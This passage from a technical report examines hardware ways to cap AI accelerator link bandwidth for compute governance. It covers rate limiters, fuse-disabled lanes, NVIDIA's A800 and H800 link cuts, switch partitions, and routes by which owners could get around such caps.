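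Ma and colleagues note that the limiter could also control other buffers in the chip. In a link controller, a much lower rate would need only a longer counter. A path that moves 256 bits per cycle at 1 GHz carries 32 GB/s. Sending once every 8,000 cycles reduces this to 4 MB/s and requires a 13-bit counter, while 1 KB/s requires a 25-bit counter. A designer could therefore choose almost any rate with little extra circuitry, which lane and speed settings don't allow. A real link controller would also need larger buffers, because link packets are longer than 256 bits.

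The limiter counts clock cycles, so doubling the clock's speed doubles the cap. Software can adjust an accelerator's main clocks, so it would be safer to count cycles of the link's own clock, which must closely match the clock of the device at the other end for the link to work.

### Where to keep the rate

The limiter has to get the value of *r* from somewhere, and this largely decides whether the cap is permanent.

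| Where *r* is kept | Who sets it | What it takes to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Firmware, each time the chip starts | Different firmware |
| Fuses | The manufacturer, separately for each chip | Not possible if each extra fuse can only lower the rate |
| Constant in the circuit | The chip's designers, for every chip of that version | A new version of the chip |

Setting the cap in a register is the most flexible option. The manufacturer can sell the same chip with different caps, correct a mistake after sale, or raise the limit if ordinary use comes to need more bandwidth. After firmware writes the register, a lock can stop other software from changing it. But the lock is released at the next restart, so anyone who can replace the firmware can remove the cap.

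With fuses, the manufacturer can still make one die and decide later which chips to cap, but it cannot raise the cap after that. Someone with the right access might be able to set more fuses after sale, so the designers should choose an encoding in which setting another fuse can only lower the rate. A few fuses are enough, since three can encode eight rates. The limiter also has to read the fuses directly, without firmware in between.

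A constant is simpler still, because the designers wire the number into the circuit and there is no stored setting to rewrite. Ma and colleagues suggest something similar for another of their throttles, whose settings could be kept in read-only memory at lower cost than in flip-flops. But every chip made from that design has the same cap, and nobody could correct a badly chosen rate in chips already sold. To sell an uncapped model, the manufacturer would need a second version with its own manufacturing masks and testing.

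Designers could combine these methods. The limiter could read one rate from a register and another from fuses or a constant, and apply the lower of the two. The manufacturer or a regulator could then lower the cap and raise it again, but never above the permanent ceiling.

### One allowance for every port

An H100 has 18 NVLinks and a PCIe connection. If each had its own 1 GB/s limiter, the chip could send 19 GB/s, and 1.34 TB of gradients would take 70 seconds instead of 22 minutes. The designers could divide 1 GB/s among the ports, giving each 53 MB/s, but an owner who used only PCIe for outside traffic would then get a nineteenth of the intended rate. A single token bucket shared by all the ports would be better.

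If a limit covers only one type of port, accelerators can send data through another. NVIDIA says that when NVLink is in "off" mode, accelerators exchange data over PCIe instead. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes this route as a slower way around a cap and suggests adding delay to PCIe to make it less attractive. Delay alone is a weak limit for gradients, because they travel in bulk and a sender with enough flow-control credits can compensate by keeping more data in flight.

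The list of ports also differs between products. According to NVIDIA's manual, some systems connect the accelerator to its host processor through a chip-to-chip link (C2C) instead of PCIe. A limiter designed for the H100's ports would not limit traffic on that link.

Counting the traffic is the easier part of enforcing a cap. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 already has counters for NVLink and PCIe traffic, and NVIDIA's Rubin generation can record the traffic on each NVLink about ten times a second. But manufacturers built such counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a mechanism that has to resist a determined owner.

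Ansari also describes a design by Petrie and colleagues that would put a separate "guarantee processor" between the accelerator and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Traffic from every port would pass through this processor, so it could apply one allowance to the total. However, on an H100 it would have to handle about 513 GB/s in each direction, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much this would slow the chip.

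A shared allowance still has to exclude traffic within the pod, or large models couldn't run. Encryption might make this possible. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes that accelerators encrypt everything they send to other chips, so that only chips given the right keys can read it. A limiter could let data pass freely if only members of the pod can decrypt it, and count everything else against the allowance. The H100 already has encryption circuits for PCIe, but NVLink would probably need its own.

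Allowances also add up across the pod, so each accelerator in the Bureau's example could send only its own 4 MB/s share, even if it handled all the outside traffic. One failure can also defeat the cap for the whole pod. The same paper points out that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between pods for all the others. One H100 with an uncapped PCIe connection could send the 1.34 TB in 21 seconds. An owner would therefore need to defeat perhaps one limiter per pod, whereas they would have to defeat a limit on computing power on every chip.

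### How long new circuits would take

Nobody can add a circuit to a finished chip, so a new limiter would have to wait for a future chip generation. CNAS estimated that hardening on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, but this covers only development. Ansari says that Aarne and colleagues, who wrote the CNAS report, expected another four years to pass before enough chips in use had the mechanisms. The total is five and a half to eight years, so if firms began at the end of 2026, the process would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

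The estimate is for a full security module. A bandwidth limiter with a constant rate should take less time to design, because it needs no licences, keys or updates. It would still need protection against physical tampering, and deployment would still take about four years, because that depends on how quickly owners replace their accelerators.

A limiter in firmware could be deployed much sooner than one built into new chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) compares the two approaches for a different mechanism, which stops a chip from working without authorisation. The same team had earlier proposed a firmware version as the quickest to deploy, but the paper describes it as vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on a single point of failure. The newer design puts thousands of small security blocks into future chips, each able to halt essential operations. Ansari estimates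 that 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Designers could repeat a bandwidth limiter in the same way, so that an attacker would have to defeat many copies.

The delay matters because manufacturers keep selling accelerators without a cap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes major changes to accelerator design as less promising for this reason, and favours methods that work on chips already in use. A limiter in the link controllers can't be added to those chips, so owners could go on training with them as long as they remain competitive.

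## Disabling links permanently on the accelerator die

A new rate limiter would take years to reach the market, but a manufacturer can switch off a chip's existing links within weeks. NVIDIA cut its accelerators' links in 2022 to keep selling them in China. If a manufacturer disables links in the right way, no firmware change can restore them. The main weakness of this method is that the manufacturer can only disable whole lanes, so it can only adjust bandwidth coarsely.

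### How one design becomes several products

Large dies often have manufacturing defects. A tiny defect can ruin one block of circuits while everything around it works, so designers include more copies of some blocks than the product needs. The manufacturer tests the blocks and sets fuses to disable the faulty ones. For example, the full H100 design has 144 processing blocks, but the version NVIDIA sells for eight-accelerator servers uses only 132.

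Manufacturers also disable working blocks so that they can sell one design as several products. This sorting, called "binning", can apply to links too. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions, for the server version and 600 GB/s for a plug-in card version. At 50 GB/s per link, that is 18 links and 12 links respectively. These figures don't show whether NVIDIA disabled the other six links on the die or left them unwired, which matters for a permanent cap.

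### Four ways to remove a lane

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* groups together caps on a chip "enforced via firmware or dedicated logic", but the two differ greatly in how long they last. A manufacturer can remove a lane in four ways, and different firmware could reverse only one of them.

A SerDes lane needs power and a steady clock signal, so designers can disable it with a fuse-controlled switch on either one. Once the manufacturer sets the fuse, firmware can still write to the lane's settings, but the circuit stays off. In many chips, the fuses don't control such switches directly. Instead, a small circuit copies the fuse values into memory cells at power-up, and those cells control the switches. The designers must therefore make sure that no software or leftover factory test mode can overwrite the copy.

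If firmware reads the fuse, the fuse only records that the lane should be off, and different firmware could ignore it. On an H100, the cap would then depend on the start-up check for approved firmware, and on NVIDIA not approving firmware that ignores the fuse. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that AI chips often have reprogrammable processors on the main die, where they are harder to tamper with. That location helps against physical tampering, but the processor could still run new code that passes the check.

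**A lane can be left unconnected in the package**, the layered base that holds the die and connects it to the circuit board. If the package has no wires for a lane, firmware can turn the lane on, but its signal cannot reach the circuit board. To restore the lane, someone would have to move the die to a different package without damaging the die or the memory stacks beside it. However, a die that has not yet been packaged can still be given full bandwidth, so an inspector would also have to account for unpackaged dies.

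**A lane left out of the design.** If the designers omit a lane's circuits, nobody can add the lane to a finished die. An uncapped product would need a separate design, as it would if the rate were wired into the circuit.

| How the manufacturer removes the lane | Can different firmware restore it? | What else could restore it | When the manufacturer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse gates power or clock | No, if software can't override the fuse value | Physical attack on the die or on the circuit that reads the fuse | After making the die |
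| Firmware reads a fuse | Yes | – | After making the die |
| No connection in the package | No | Moving the die to another package | Before packaging |
| No circuits on the die | No | Nothing short of a different chip | During design |

An owner who measures throughput would get the same result in all four cases. Software can also turn off links temporarily. A server guide that NVIDIA still updates (NVIDIA, 2019) describes a way of dividing an A100 server among customers that gives each accelerator in a pair only 2 of its 12 links. The guide also describes a tool that counts the links between accelerators by reading the switches' routing tables. An inspector could use it to see how many links a server is set up to use, but not whether the others could ever work. Checking that would require design documents and probably a laboratory examination of sample chips.

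### What NVIDIA cut from the A800 and H800

The A800 and H800, whose links NVIDIA slowed to stay below the 600 GB/s export threshold, are the closest commercial precedents for a permanent link limit.

The A800 appears to have eight NVLink links, four fewer than the A100. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists NVLink speed as the only difference between the two chips, with 400 GB/s on the A800 and 600 GB/s on the A100. The A100 has 12 links of 50 GB/s each, so 400 GB/s corresponds to eight. NVIDIA's guide confirms that servers with the two chips have different numbers of links, but doesn't give the A800's number. ALLPCB, a circuit-board supplier, states that the number fell from 12 to 8.

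Press reports of the H800's bandwidth are inconsistent. Data Center Dynamics and Tom's Hardware both put it at around 300 GB/s. Tom's Hardware derived its figure from a Reuters source, who said NVIDIA had cut the H100's rate by about half, but half of the H100's 900 GB/s is 450 GB/s. The 300 GB/s figure may have come from mistakenly halving 600 GB/s, the bandwidth of the A100 and of the H100's PCIe version.

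Better sources put the H800's NVLink bandwidth at 400 GB/s. NVIDIA's guide lists eight NVLinks per H800 in an eight-accelerator server, compared with 18 per H100, and each link carries 50 GB/s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also reports a cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. It comes from DeepSeek, the Chinese company that trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms with AI accelerators, lists 400 GB/s for its H800 servers.

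| Accelerator | NVLinks | Both directions added | Per direction | Share of original bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 12 | 600 GB/s | 300 GB/s | – |
| A800 | 8 | 400 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 67% |
| H100 | 18 | 900 GB/s | 450 GB/s | – |
| H800 | 8 | 400 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 44% |

NVIDIA disabled more links than the rule required. Even with PCIe traffic included, an A100 could have kept ten links and an H100 nine. NVIDIA may have chosen eight because of the wiring. An H100 server has four switch chips, so eight links allow two to each. An A100 has two links to each of six switches, so eight links would fully connect it to four of them. If even wiring was the reason, the practical way to disable links in a server like this is several at a time.

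### How NVIDIA made the cuts

There appears to be no public description of how NVIDIA disabled the links. The company told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the US limit (Lee, 2022, *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*). In AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, a spokesperson said the chip's hardware keeps it within the limit but did not mention fuses or any other mechanism. NVIDIA declined to say exactly how the H800 differs from the H100. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* guessed that the method resembled the lock NVIDIA had used to slow cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards.

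The A800 almost certainly has all of the A100's link circuits, with some of them disabled or unconnected, because NVIDIA had too little time to design and manufacture a new die. NVIDIA had known since late August 2022 that the A100 would need a licence. The US published its rule in early October, and NVIDIA confirmed the A800 about a month later. According to Lee, the company said that production had begun in "Q3", which could mean the calendar quarter, ending in September, or NVIDIA's own financial quarter, ending in October. Even the later date allows only about two months from when NVIDIA learned of the licence requirement.

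That leaves a gating fuse, firmware that reads a fuse, missing connections in the package, or a combination. NVIDIA's reference to hardware makes a limit in ordinary, replaceable firmware less likely. But a company could also call a limit hardware-based if it were set in firmware and the chip's hardware accepted only approved firmware, and in that case NVIDIA could still restore the links. The A800 shows that a manufacturer can bring a chip with fewer links to market very quickly, but not how well the limit would withstand a determined attacker. An owner who restored the missing links would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

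### Why the steps are too large

The smallest amount of bandwidth that this method can leave on a link is one lane. NVLink can apparently run that way, since NVIDIA's guide describes a power-saving "Single Lane Mode" that a switch may enter when it overheats. An H100 lane's 12.5 GB/s is far more than the 1.74 MB/s that a 1 Gb/s cap on a 72-accelerator rack allows each accelerator:

12.5 GB/s ÷ 1.74 MB/s ≈ 7,200

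One lane is 100,000 times as fast as the 1 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart give as an example of a low limit for a whole pod.

The table below shows what these speeds mean for a pod of 72 accelerators sending 1.34 TB, the size of one set of gradients for a model with 671 billion parameters. It assumes that the remaining lanes lead out of the pod and that all accelerators send at once.

| Left on each accelerator | Per accelerator | Whole pod | Time to send 1.34 TB |
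|---|---|---|---|
| 18 NVLinks (H100) | 450 GB/s | 32.4 TB/s | 0.04 seconds |
| 8 NVLinks (H800) | 200 GB/s | 14.4 TB/s | 0.09 seconds |
| 1 NVLink | 25 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 0.7 seconds |
| 1 NVLink lane | 12.5 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1.5 seconds |
| 1 PCIe lane at its slowest speed | 250 MB/s | 18 GB/s | 74 seconds |
| Share of a 1 Gb/s rack cap | 1.7 MB/s | 125 MB/s | 3 hours |

If a training step takes ten seconds, a 1.5-second exchange is a minor delay. An exchange over the slowest PCIe lane would take 74 seconds, which would obstruct ordinary training but hardly matter to a developer who exchanged gradients only once every 500 steps. That lane is still 144 times faster than the rack cap allows, and holding it to that speed requires a permanent speed limit as well as disabled lanes.

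Removing lanes does slow traffic inside a pod, which affects ordinary users as well as developers. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3 could write an answer if communication were the only limit. Each accelerator handles 32 tokens at a time and sends each token's data to nine parts of the model, then collects the results. This comes to about 6 MB for each of the model's 61 layers. Their method counts the transfer time twice per layer, because the accelerators work on two batches in turn:

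time per token = 2 × 61 × 6.05 MB ÷ bandwidth

At 50 GB/s, the speed of a typical network card, this formula gives 14.8 milliseconds per token, or about 67 tokens per second for each user. The rate is about 1,200 tokens per second at the GB200's 900 GB/s, 610 at the H100's 450 GB/s, 270 at the H800's 200 GB/s and 17 with a single H100 lane. These are theoretical maximums for accelerators all joined at the stated speed, so real systems would be slower. Cutting an H100 to one lane would make the model about 36 times slower for its users but add only a second and a half to each exchange of gradients between pods.

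Training also uses this traffic inside the pod, so a deep cut would slow each step. The H800's cut was not deep enough to stop DeepSeek from training V3, and it did not limit the servers' separate network cards.

Disabling lanes is more useful for removing a connection entirely than for slowing one. A manufacturer could permanently disable a port that ordinary customers don't need, such as a second type of link that could carry data around a cap. Fewer ports would then need a rate limiter. But an accelerator needs at least one working connection to load models and receive requests, and removing lanes alone can't reduce that connection to a low rate.

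### Faster lanes in later generations

Lanes have become faster with each recent generation, so the smallest possible step has grown:

| Accelerator | One NVLink lane, per direction | Compared with 1.7 MB/s | Links that fit within 200 GB/s per direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 6.25 GB/s | 3,600 times | 8 of 12 |
| H100 | 12.5 GB/s | 7,200 times | 8 of 18 |
| GB200 | 25 GB/s | 14,400 times | 4 of 18 |

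A rule that allowed eight links would let a GB200 transfer 800 GB/s in both directions combined, twice the H800's 400 GB/s. A rule written in GB/s avoids this, but manufacturers would have to disable a larger share of the bandwidth on each new generation of chips. GIGABYTE's 2026 brochure for the Rubin generation gives a preliminary total of 260 TB/s for 72 accelerators, or about 3.6 TB/s each, again in both directions combined. To stay at 400 GB/s, a Rubin accelerator would have to give up eight-ninths of its NVLink bandwidth.

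The remaining lanes also need a permanent speed limit. Suppose a manufacturer leaves one PCIe 5.0 lane working and firmware holds it at 2.5 Gb/s. Different firmware could raise it to 32 Gb/s, and the lane would then carry almost 16 times as much data, partly because the faster setting uses a more efficient encoding. A regulator should therefore count each remaining lane at the highest speed its circuits can reach, unless a fuse or the circuit design prevents that speed.

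### Yield, cost and stranded chips

Selling a version with fewer links can improve yield, the share of dies that a manufacturer can sell, because some dies with faulty links become usable. Suppose, for illustration, that each link on an H100 had a 1% chance of a fault, independently of the others. All 18 links would work on about 83% of dies (0.99<sup>18</sup>), so roughly one die in six would fail as a full-speed product. Nearly all of those dies would still have eight working links. The gain would be smaller if the circuit board needed eight particular links, since a fault in any of those would still make the die unusable.

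A large order for capped chips would soon use up the faulty dies, and the manufacturer would then have to disable working links. Setting fuses adds little to the cost of testing a chip. The larger cost is that the manufacturer pays for a full die and sells a less capable product. NVIDIA evidently thought this worthwhile; Lee reported that the company had about $400 million of sales to China at risk in a single quarter.

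A permanent cut is also a risk for the manufacturer because the rules can change. In October 2023 the US government dropped the bandwidth condition, and the A800 and H800 came under the new controls despite their slower links. NVIDIA learned within days that the restrictions on these chips applied immediately. Fortune (2023) covered a report that the new rules could cancel $5 billion of advanced chip orders from China. Lenovo Press listed Lenovo's A800 products as withdrawn on 26 October.

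If NVIDIA had been able to restore the missing links, it could have sold leftover A800s elsewhere as A100s. If the cut was permanent, it could sell them only to customers who would accept slower links. NVIDIA also offered an A800 for workstations, where one or two accelerators are enough for many uses.

### How well fuses resist physical attack

Much of the published research on attacking fuses concerns the cryptographic keys stored in them, which researchers have read with laboratory equipment. Reading a fuse doesn't threaten a disabled lane, because the owner already knows the lane is off. To turn the lane back on, an attacker has to change what the chip does.

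One option is to have a specialist laboratory modify the wiring on the finished die, as manufacturers do to test repairs to prototypes. The work is slow and can destroy the chip, and a data-centre accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars. An owner might accept the delay and risk for one chip but would struggle to repeat the work for thousands.

The circuit that reads the fuses may be an easier target. In a public hacking contest that Raspberry Pi launched in 2024, a researcher reactivated processor cores that fuses were meant to disable permanently on a small chip, which shows that the protection can fail while the fuses stay intact. That chip is far simpler than an AI accelerator, so an H100 may not have the same weakness. But an attack on the reading circuit could be cheaper to repeat than rewiring each die, so designers should plan for it. They could store each setting in several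 fuses, check the values repeatedly while the chip runs, and keep the lane off whenever the values disagree.

The number of chips an attacker must alter depends on what the cut is meant to limit. A cut like the H800's slows each accelerator separately, so an owner would have to restore links on every one to undo it. If the disabled links were the pod's only fast connection to the outside, restoring them on one accelerator could be enough, just as defeating one rate limiter could be.

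A manufacturer can make both attacks harder by using a gating fuse and also leaving the lane's connections out of the package. Even if an attacker got the lane's circuits to start, no wire would carry the signal out.

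## Limiting bandwidth in the switches between accelerators

In an eight-accelerator H100 server, every NVLink connects to a switch, so a manufacturer could put a limit in the switches without changing the accelerators. Switches are better suited to limiting how many accelerators an owner can connect than to slowing the accelerators down. A limit in the switches would last only if the accelerators could not work with any other switch, and it would cover only the scale-up network.

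### How a switch forwards data

NVIDIA doesn't publish its switch designs in full, but its management guide and the error messages listed there show the main steps. When accelerator A sends data to accelerator B:

1. A looks up B in its own routing table, picks one of its links and sends a packet.
2. The switch port that receives the packet checks it for errors and looks up B in the switch's routing table. If A isn't allowed to reach B, the switch reports an error and A's NVLink traffic stalls.
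3. A crossbar, a set of internal connections that can join any input to any output, carries the packet to a port that leads to B.
4. That port waits until B has room for the packet, then sends it.

Management software fills in the tables. In an H100 server, this software is Fabric Manager, which runs on the host processor and needs root access by default. According to NVIDIA, if Fabric Manager stops, jobs already running continue, but new ones normally fail to start.

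The GB200 rack has nine switch trays with two switch chips each. Each chip has 72 ports, one for each accelerator, so data crosses only one switch between any two accelerators. The trays have their own operating system, and one tray runs the control software for the whole rack. NVIDIA's manual for that operating system (2025) describes a command administrators can use to turn individual ports on or off.

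Administrators can also divide the rack's accelerators into partitions, with no NVLink path from one partition to another. By default, all 72 accelerators are in one partition. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* shows how to replace it with two partitions of 36 by entering commands on a switch and then resetting the accelerators.

### Speed and group size

Each accelerator's connection speed is independent of the number of accelerators in the group. In NVIDIA's eight-accelerator B200 server, two 72-port switch chips each have nine links to every accelerator. In the GB200 rack, 18 such chips each have one link to every accelerator. In both machines, each accelerator has 18 links and can send 900 GB/s, but the rack connects nine times as many accelerators.

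Slower connections inside a pod mainly hurt its users, so limiting the pod's size better serves the purpose of a bandwidth cap. This limit will also matter more as pods grow. NVIDIA plans NVLink pods of up to 1,152 accelerators. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which are much slower than the accelerators those pods will contain. One such pod could probably train a similar model without sending any gradients through a network card, in which case even a very strict cap on network cards would fail without a limit on pod size.

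### Five possible limits

| Limit | What it restricts | Smallest step | Closest existing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer ports per accelerator | Speed | One link (25 GB/s on an H100, 50 GB/s on a GB200) | Ports that administrators can turn off |
| Slower ports | Speed | Slowest speed the port supports | InfiniBand ports with several speeds |
| Rate limiter per port | Speed | Almost any rate | Rate limiters in ordinary Ethernet switches |
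| Fixed partitions | Group size | One accelerator | Partitions set in software |
| No external ports | Group size | One server or rack | Single-rack GB200 and GB300 systems |

**Fewer or slower ports.** Turning off an accelerator's switch ports has the same drawback as disabling links on its die, because even one link is thousands of times too fast for the lower caps. Slower ports would help more at the edge of the pod. NVIDIA's manual lists only "up" and "down" as settings for NVLink ports, but its InfiniBand switches support several speeds and can use one, two or four lanes. One lane at the slowest InfiniBand speed carries 250 MB/s, as much as the slowest PCIe lane. If a 72-accelerator rack shared one such connection to the outside, sending the 1.34 TB of gradients from a 671-billion-parameter model would take an hour and a half.

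NVIDIA's newest NVLink switches share some of their circuit design with its InfiniBand switches, so designing a slow NVLink port may require a fairly small change. The port would still need a permanent lock on its speed.

A rate limiter in an accelerator's link controller needs cryptography to distinguish pod members from outsiders. A limiter on a switch port can instead rely on where the port is wired. The GB200 generation's switch trays have backplane ports that lead to accelerators in the same rack and, in some versions, front-panel ports that lead to other racks. A designer could put limiters on the front-panel ports alone and leave traffic inside the rack at full speed.

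Separate allowances add up here too, so a single outside port with a single limiter would be simplest. The switch would also need separate queues for outside traffic, because packets waiting at a slow port can fill the buffers and delay data meant for other accelerators.

**Fixed partitions.** NVIDIA's standard partitions don't reduce speed within a group. An H100 in a group of two or four keeps all 18 links, while an H100 alone has none. The owner can redefine the groups in a configuration file. To make a partition permanent, a manufacturer would have to build the switch so that certain ports could never exchange data, whatever the routing table contained.

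According to NVIDIA's guide to partitions on GB200 systems (2025), a partition can identify its accelerators by either their unique identifiers or their positions in the rack. A permanent partition should use positions so that the owner can replace a failed accelerator, which a pod that accepts only its original members doesn't allow.

The 72 accelerators in a GB200 rack have 1,296 NVLinks in total, and the rack's switches have 1,296 ports, so no port is left for a second rack. Lenovo Press describes the switch tray in the newer GB300 rack as "non-scalable". These racks are the closest commercial example of a hardware limit on group size.

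NVIDIA's guide also covers a version that joins two racks of 36 accelerators. If each rack's nine switch trays hold two 72-port chips each, as in the single-rack version, half of the rack's 1,296 ports are free to connect to the other rack. Those 648 ports could together carry 32.4 TB/s in each direction, about 32,000 times the limit in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 example. Anyone who relies on a rack having no external ports would have to make sure the owner couldn't fit trays from the two-rack version.

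An unused switch port matters only if wires lead from it to outside the server. The four switches in an H100 server have 256 ports, and the accelerators use 144 of them. NVIDIA doesn't support connecting the accelerator boards of two H100 servers by NVLink, although it supported this for the A100.

### What happens without one of the switches

An H100 has 5, 5, 4 and 4 links to the server's four switches, so removing one switch takes away four or five of them:

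| Switches removed | Links left per accelerator | Per direction | Both directions added | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 100% |
| One with four links | 14 | 350 GB/s | 700 GB/s | 78% |
| One with five links | 13 | 325 GB/s | 650 GB/s | 72% |
| Any two | 8 to 10 | 200–250 GB/s | 400–500 GB/s | 44–56% |
| Any three | 4 or 5 | 100–125 GB/s | 200–250 GB/s | 22–28% |

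Removing one switch would leave the server above the 2022 export threshold of 600 GB/s. Removing both five-link switches would leave eight links, the same number as on an H800.

These figures are arithmetic and don't describe a supported way to run the server. Whether a missing switch slows a machine or stops it depends on how the manufacturer designed the system. If an H100 server is missing a switch, its accelerators can't finish registering with the NVLink network and programs that use them fail to start, according to NVIDIA's guide. An A100 server can run on five of its six switches, at five-sixths of its normal NVLink bandwidth. In a single GB200 rack, one failed switch cuts off NVLink for all the accelerators. AMD spreads each accelerator's 18 connections across separate switch trays in its Helios rack, and says the system keeps running when one path fails.

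Even if an H100 server ran with three switches, the lower bandwidth would do little to limit large training runs, because the server's eight network cards could still send 400 GB/s to other servers. The theoretical maximum speed of generating text for each user would fall from about 610 tokens per second to between 440 and 470, according to the formula Zhao and colleagues used for DeepSeek-V3.

### UALink and Ethernet switches

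NVIDIA owns NVLink, but other companies are developing scale-up networks based on open standards. One such standard is UALink, from a consortium whose backers include AMD, Cisco and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. According to the UALink Consortium's *Specifications*, version 1.0 runs at 200 Gb/s per lane and can join up to 1,024 accelerators in a "pod", far more than the small group a bandwidth cap would allow.

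*UALink 2.0 Targets NVIDIA's Grip on AI Interconnects* reported that the consortium released version 2.0 in April 2026, before any hardware based on the first version had reached the market. The new version standardises central management of the switches. This could help a regulator inspect them, since the same tools should work on switches from different companies, but it would also make it easier for owners to change settings across a whole system.

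Version 2.0 also lets switches do calculations on the data passing through them, which some NVLink switches can already do. This can loosen a bandwidth cap. In a common method of averaging gradients, each accelerator sends almost twice as much data as its gradients contain, once while the group adds them up and again while it shares the result. If the switch does the adding, each accelerator sends its gradients only once, so a limit on bytes would allow almost twice as many exchanges in the same time.

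The other main way to connect accelerators is through Ethernet switches. AMD's Helios carries UALink traffic over Ethernet, and its 72 accelerators have a combined bandwidth of 260 TB/s, the same as NVIDIA's Rubin rack. Broadcom (2026) offers an Ethernet switch chip for scale-up networks, the Tomahawk Ultra, with a capacity of 51.2 Tb/s, compared with 28.8 Tb/s for the switch chip in a GB200 rack. Ethernet switches commonly include rate limiters, so a manufacturer might be able to make the limit in an existing circuit permanent instead of designing a new circuit.

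More suppliers are entering the market. Astera Labs has begun shipping its Scorpio X scale-up switches in initial production volumes. The largest has 320 lanes, enough for about 80 accelerators, according to Converge Digest's *Astera Labs Ships 320-Lane Scorpio Fabric Switch for AI Scale-Up Clusters*. Upscale AI, a start-up, is developing a chip that will support both UALink and ESUN, an Ethernet-based standard. A rule for NVLink switches could focus on one company, but a rule for all switches between accelerators would have to cover these suppliers too.

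### The case for using switches

A GB200 rack has one switch chip for every four accelerators, so limiting bandwidth in the switches would leave a manufacturer fewer chips to modify, and an inspector fewer to check, than limiting it in the accelerators. However, the limit has to work in every switch chip. Each accelerator has a link to all 18 chips, so a single chip without the limit could connect all 72 accelerators at 50 GB/s each, which would be enough to defeat a permanent partition.

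The larger advantage is that switches can be replaced without making new accelerator chips. Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray* gives instructions for a trained technician to take out a tray, so a manufacturer could fit capped trays to racks that customers already own. Designing a new switch chip would still take time, but nobody would have to wait for owners to replace their accelerators. An H100 server would be harder to convert because its switches share a board with the accelerators.

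Inspection could also build on existing features. For GB200 racks, NVIDIA (2026) supplies a signed file of reference information for the switch chip's firmware. An inspector could use it to check the installed firmware against the approved version, but a match wouldn't prove that a port was physically disabled. The tool that reads routing tables in older servers doesn't work on the B200.

If a technician can install a tray in an existing rack, the owner can also remove it. Scher and Thiergart rely on inspectors to catch such swaps, but a permanent cap can't depend on inspections.

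### Objections and possible answers

The obvious way around a capped switch is to connect the accelerators without it. NVIDIA has sold plug-in H100 cards that connect directly to each other over NVLink through a small bridge. Fixed wiring makes this harder in a server or rack, but the accelerator's links would still work if someone connected them to something else. An owner could also look for an uncapped switch. There are few NVLink switches to choose from, but companies that use open standards have several suppliers, including Marvell, which offers to build custom UALink switches.

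An accelerator that accepts only approved switches would solve both problems. When a link starts, the accelerator could send the switch a random number, which the switch would sign with a secret key stored in its chip. If the signature was wrong or missing, the accelerator would keep the link off. Another accelerator connected directly by cable would fail the same test. The accelerator and switch would also have to encrypt the data they exchange, so that nobody could redirect it after the check.

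Some of the technology needed to protect against substitute switches already exists. NVIDIA's guide mentions encryption for NVLink, and Broadcom lists two encryption methods for Ethernet scale-up networks. H100s already depend on their switches to some extent, since programs won't start if a switch is missing, but this is a way of handling faults and doesn't protect against a substitute switch.

The check would remove much of the switch's main advantage, because it has to take place in the accelerator and so needs new silicon, or new firmware that someone might later replace. Accelerators already in use would accept any compatible switch until they received the check. An attacker who extracted the key from one approved switch could also build others that passed the check, unless accelerators had a way to reject stolen keys.

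A second objection is that owners control today's switches. NVIDIA designed partitions to separate customers who share a machine, and the owner decides who belongs in each one. An administrator can delete partitions, turn ports back on, or set the software to discard custom partitions and put all 72 accelerators back in one group when it restarts. Customers can also install their own certificates for the services that manage the switches.

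The limit needs to be somewhere those settings can't override it. Fuses could disable a port or block traffic between two sets of ports, and the manufacturer could leave unwanted ports unconnected. Administrators could still split the permitted group of accelerators into smaller groups, but they couldn't enlarge it. Signed firmware would also stop ordinary administrators from changing the limit, but the limit wouldn't be permanent.

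The third objection is that traffic leaving over PCIe bypasses the scale-up switches. *NVLink Partition Management* warns that partitions don't isolate other networks or storage. If an owner split an H100 server into two permanent groups of four GPUs, each group would still have four network cards with a combined bandwidth of 200 GB/s. The groups could exchange 1.34 TB of gradients through those cards in about seven seconds.

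No change to the switch can fix this. One option is to also cap the network cards or the cables that leave the rack. Another is to build accelerators whose only fast connection is the scale-up network, so that all their bulk traffic has to cross an approved switch. Models and users' requests would then also have to come in through that switch, which would need an outside port with its own rate limiter.

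## What a cap on accelerator links misses when separate network cards carry traffic

Each accelerator in the reference server has its own 400 Gb/s network card, which carries 50 GB/s, fifty times what the accelerator could send over NVLinks capped at 1 GB/s. Even if the server had no NVLinks, its eight accelerators could still send a total of 400 GB/s to other servers.

The gap is wider in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 example, in which up to 256 accelerators share 1 GB/s of bandwidth to the outside. The network cards for 256 accelerators can carry 12.8 TB/s. Nine reference servers, with 72 accelerators in total, could send the 1.34 TB of gradients from a 671-billion-parameter model in about 0.4 seconds.

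Removing NVLink would mostly slow traffic inside the server, and would make a model like DeepSeek-V3 up to nine times slower for its users. Traffic between servers would continue at full speed.

### How a network card reads an accelerator's memory

NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) explains how a network card can exchange data with an accelerator directly over PCIe. The accelerator exposes part of its memory as a range of addresses that other PCIe devices can reach. A transfer to another server then works as follows:

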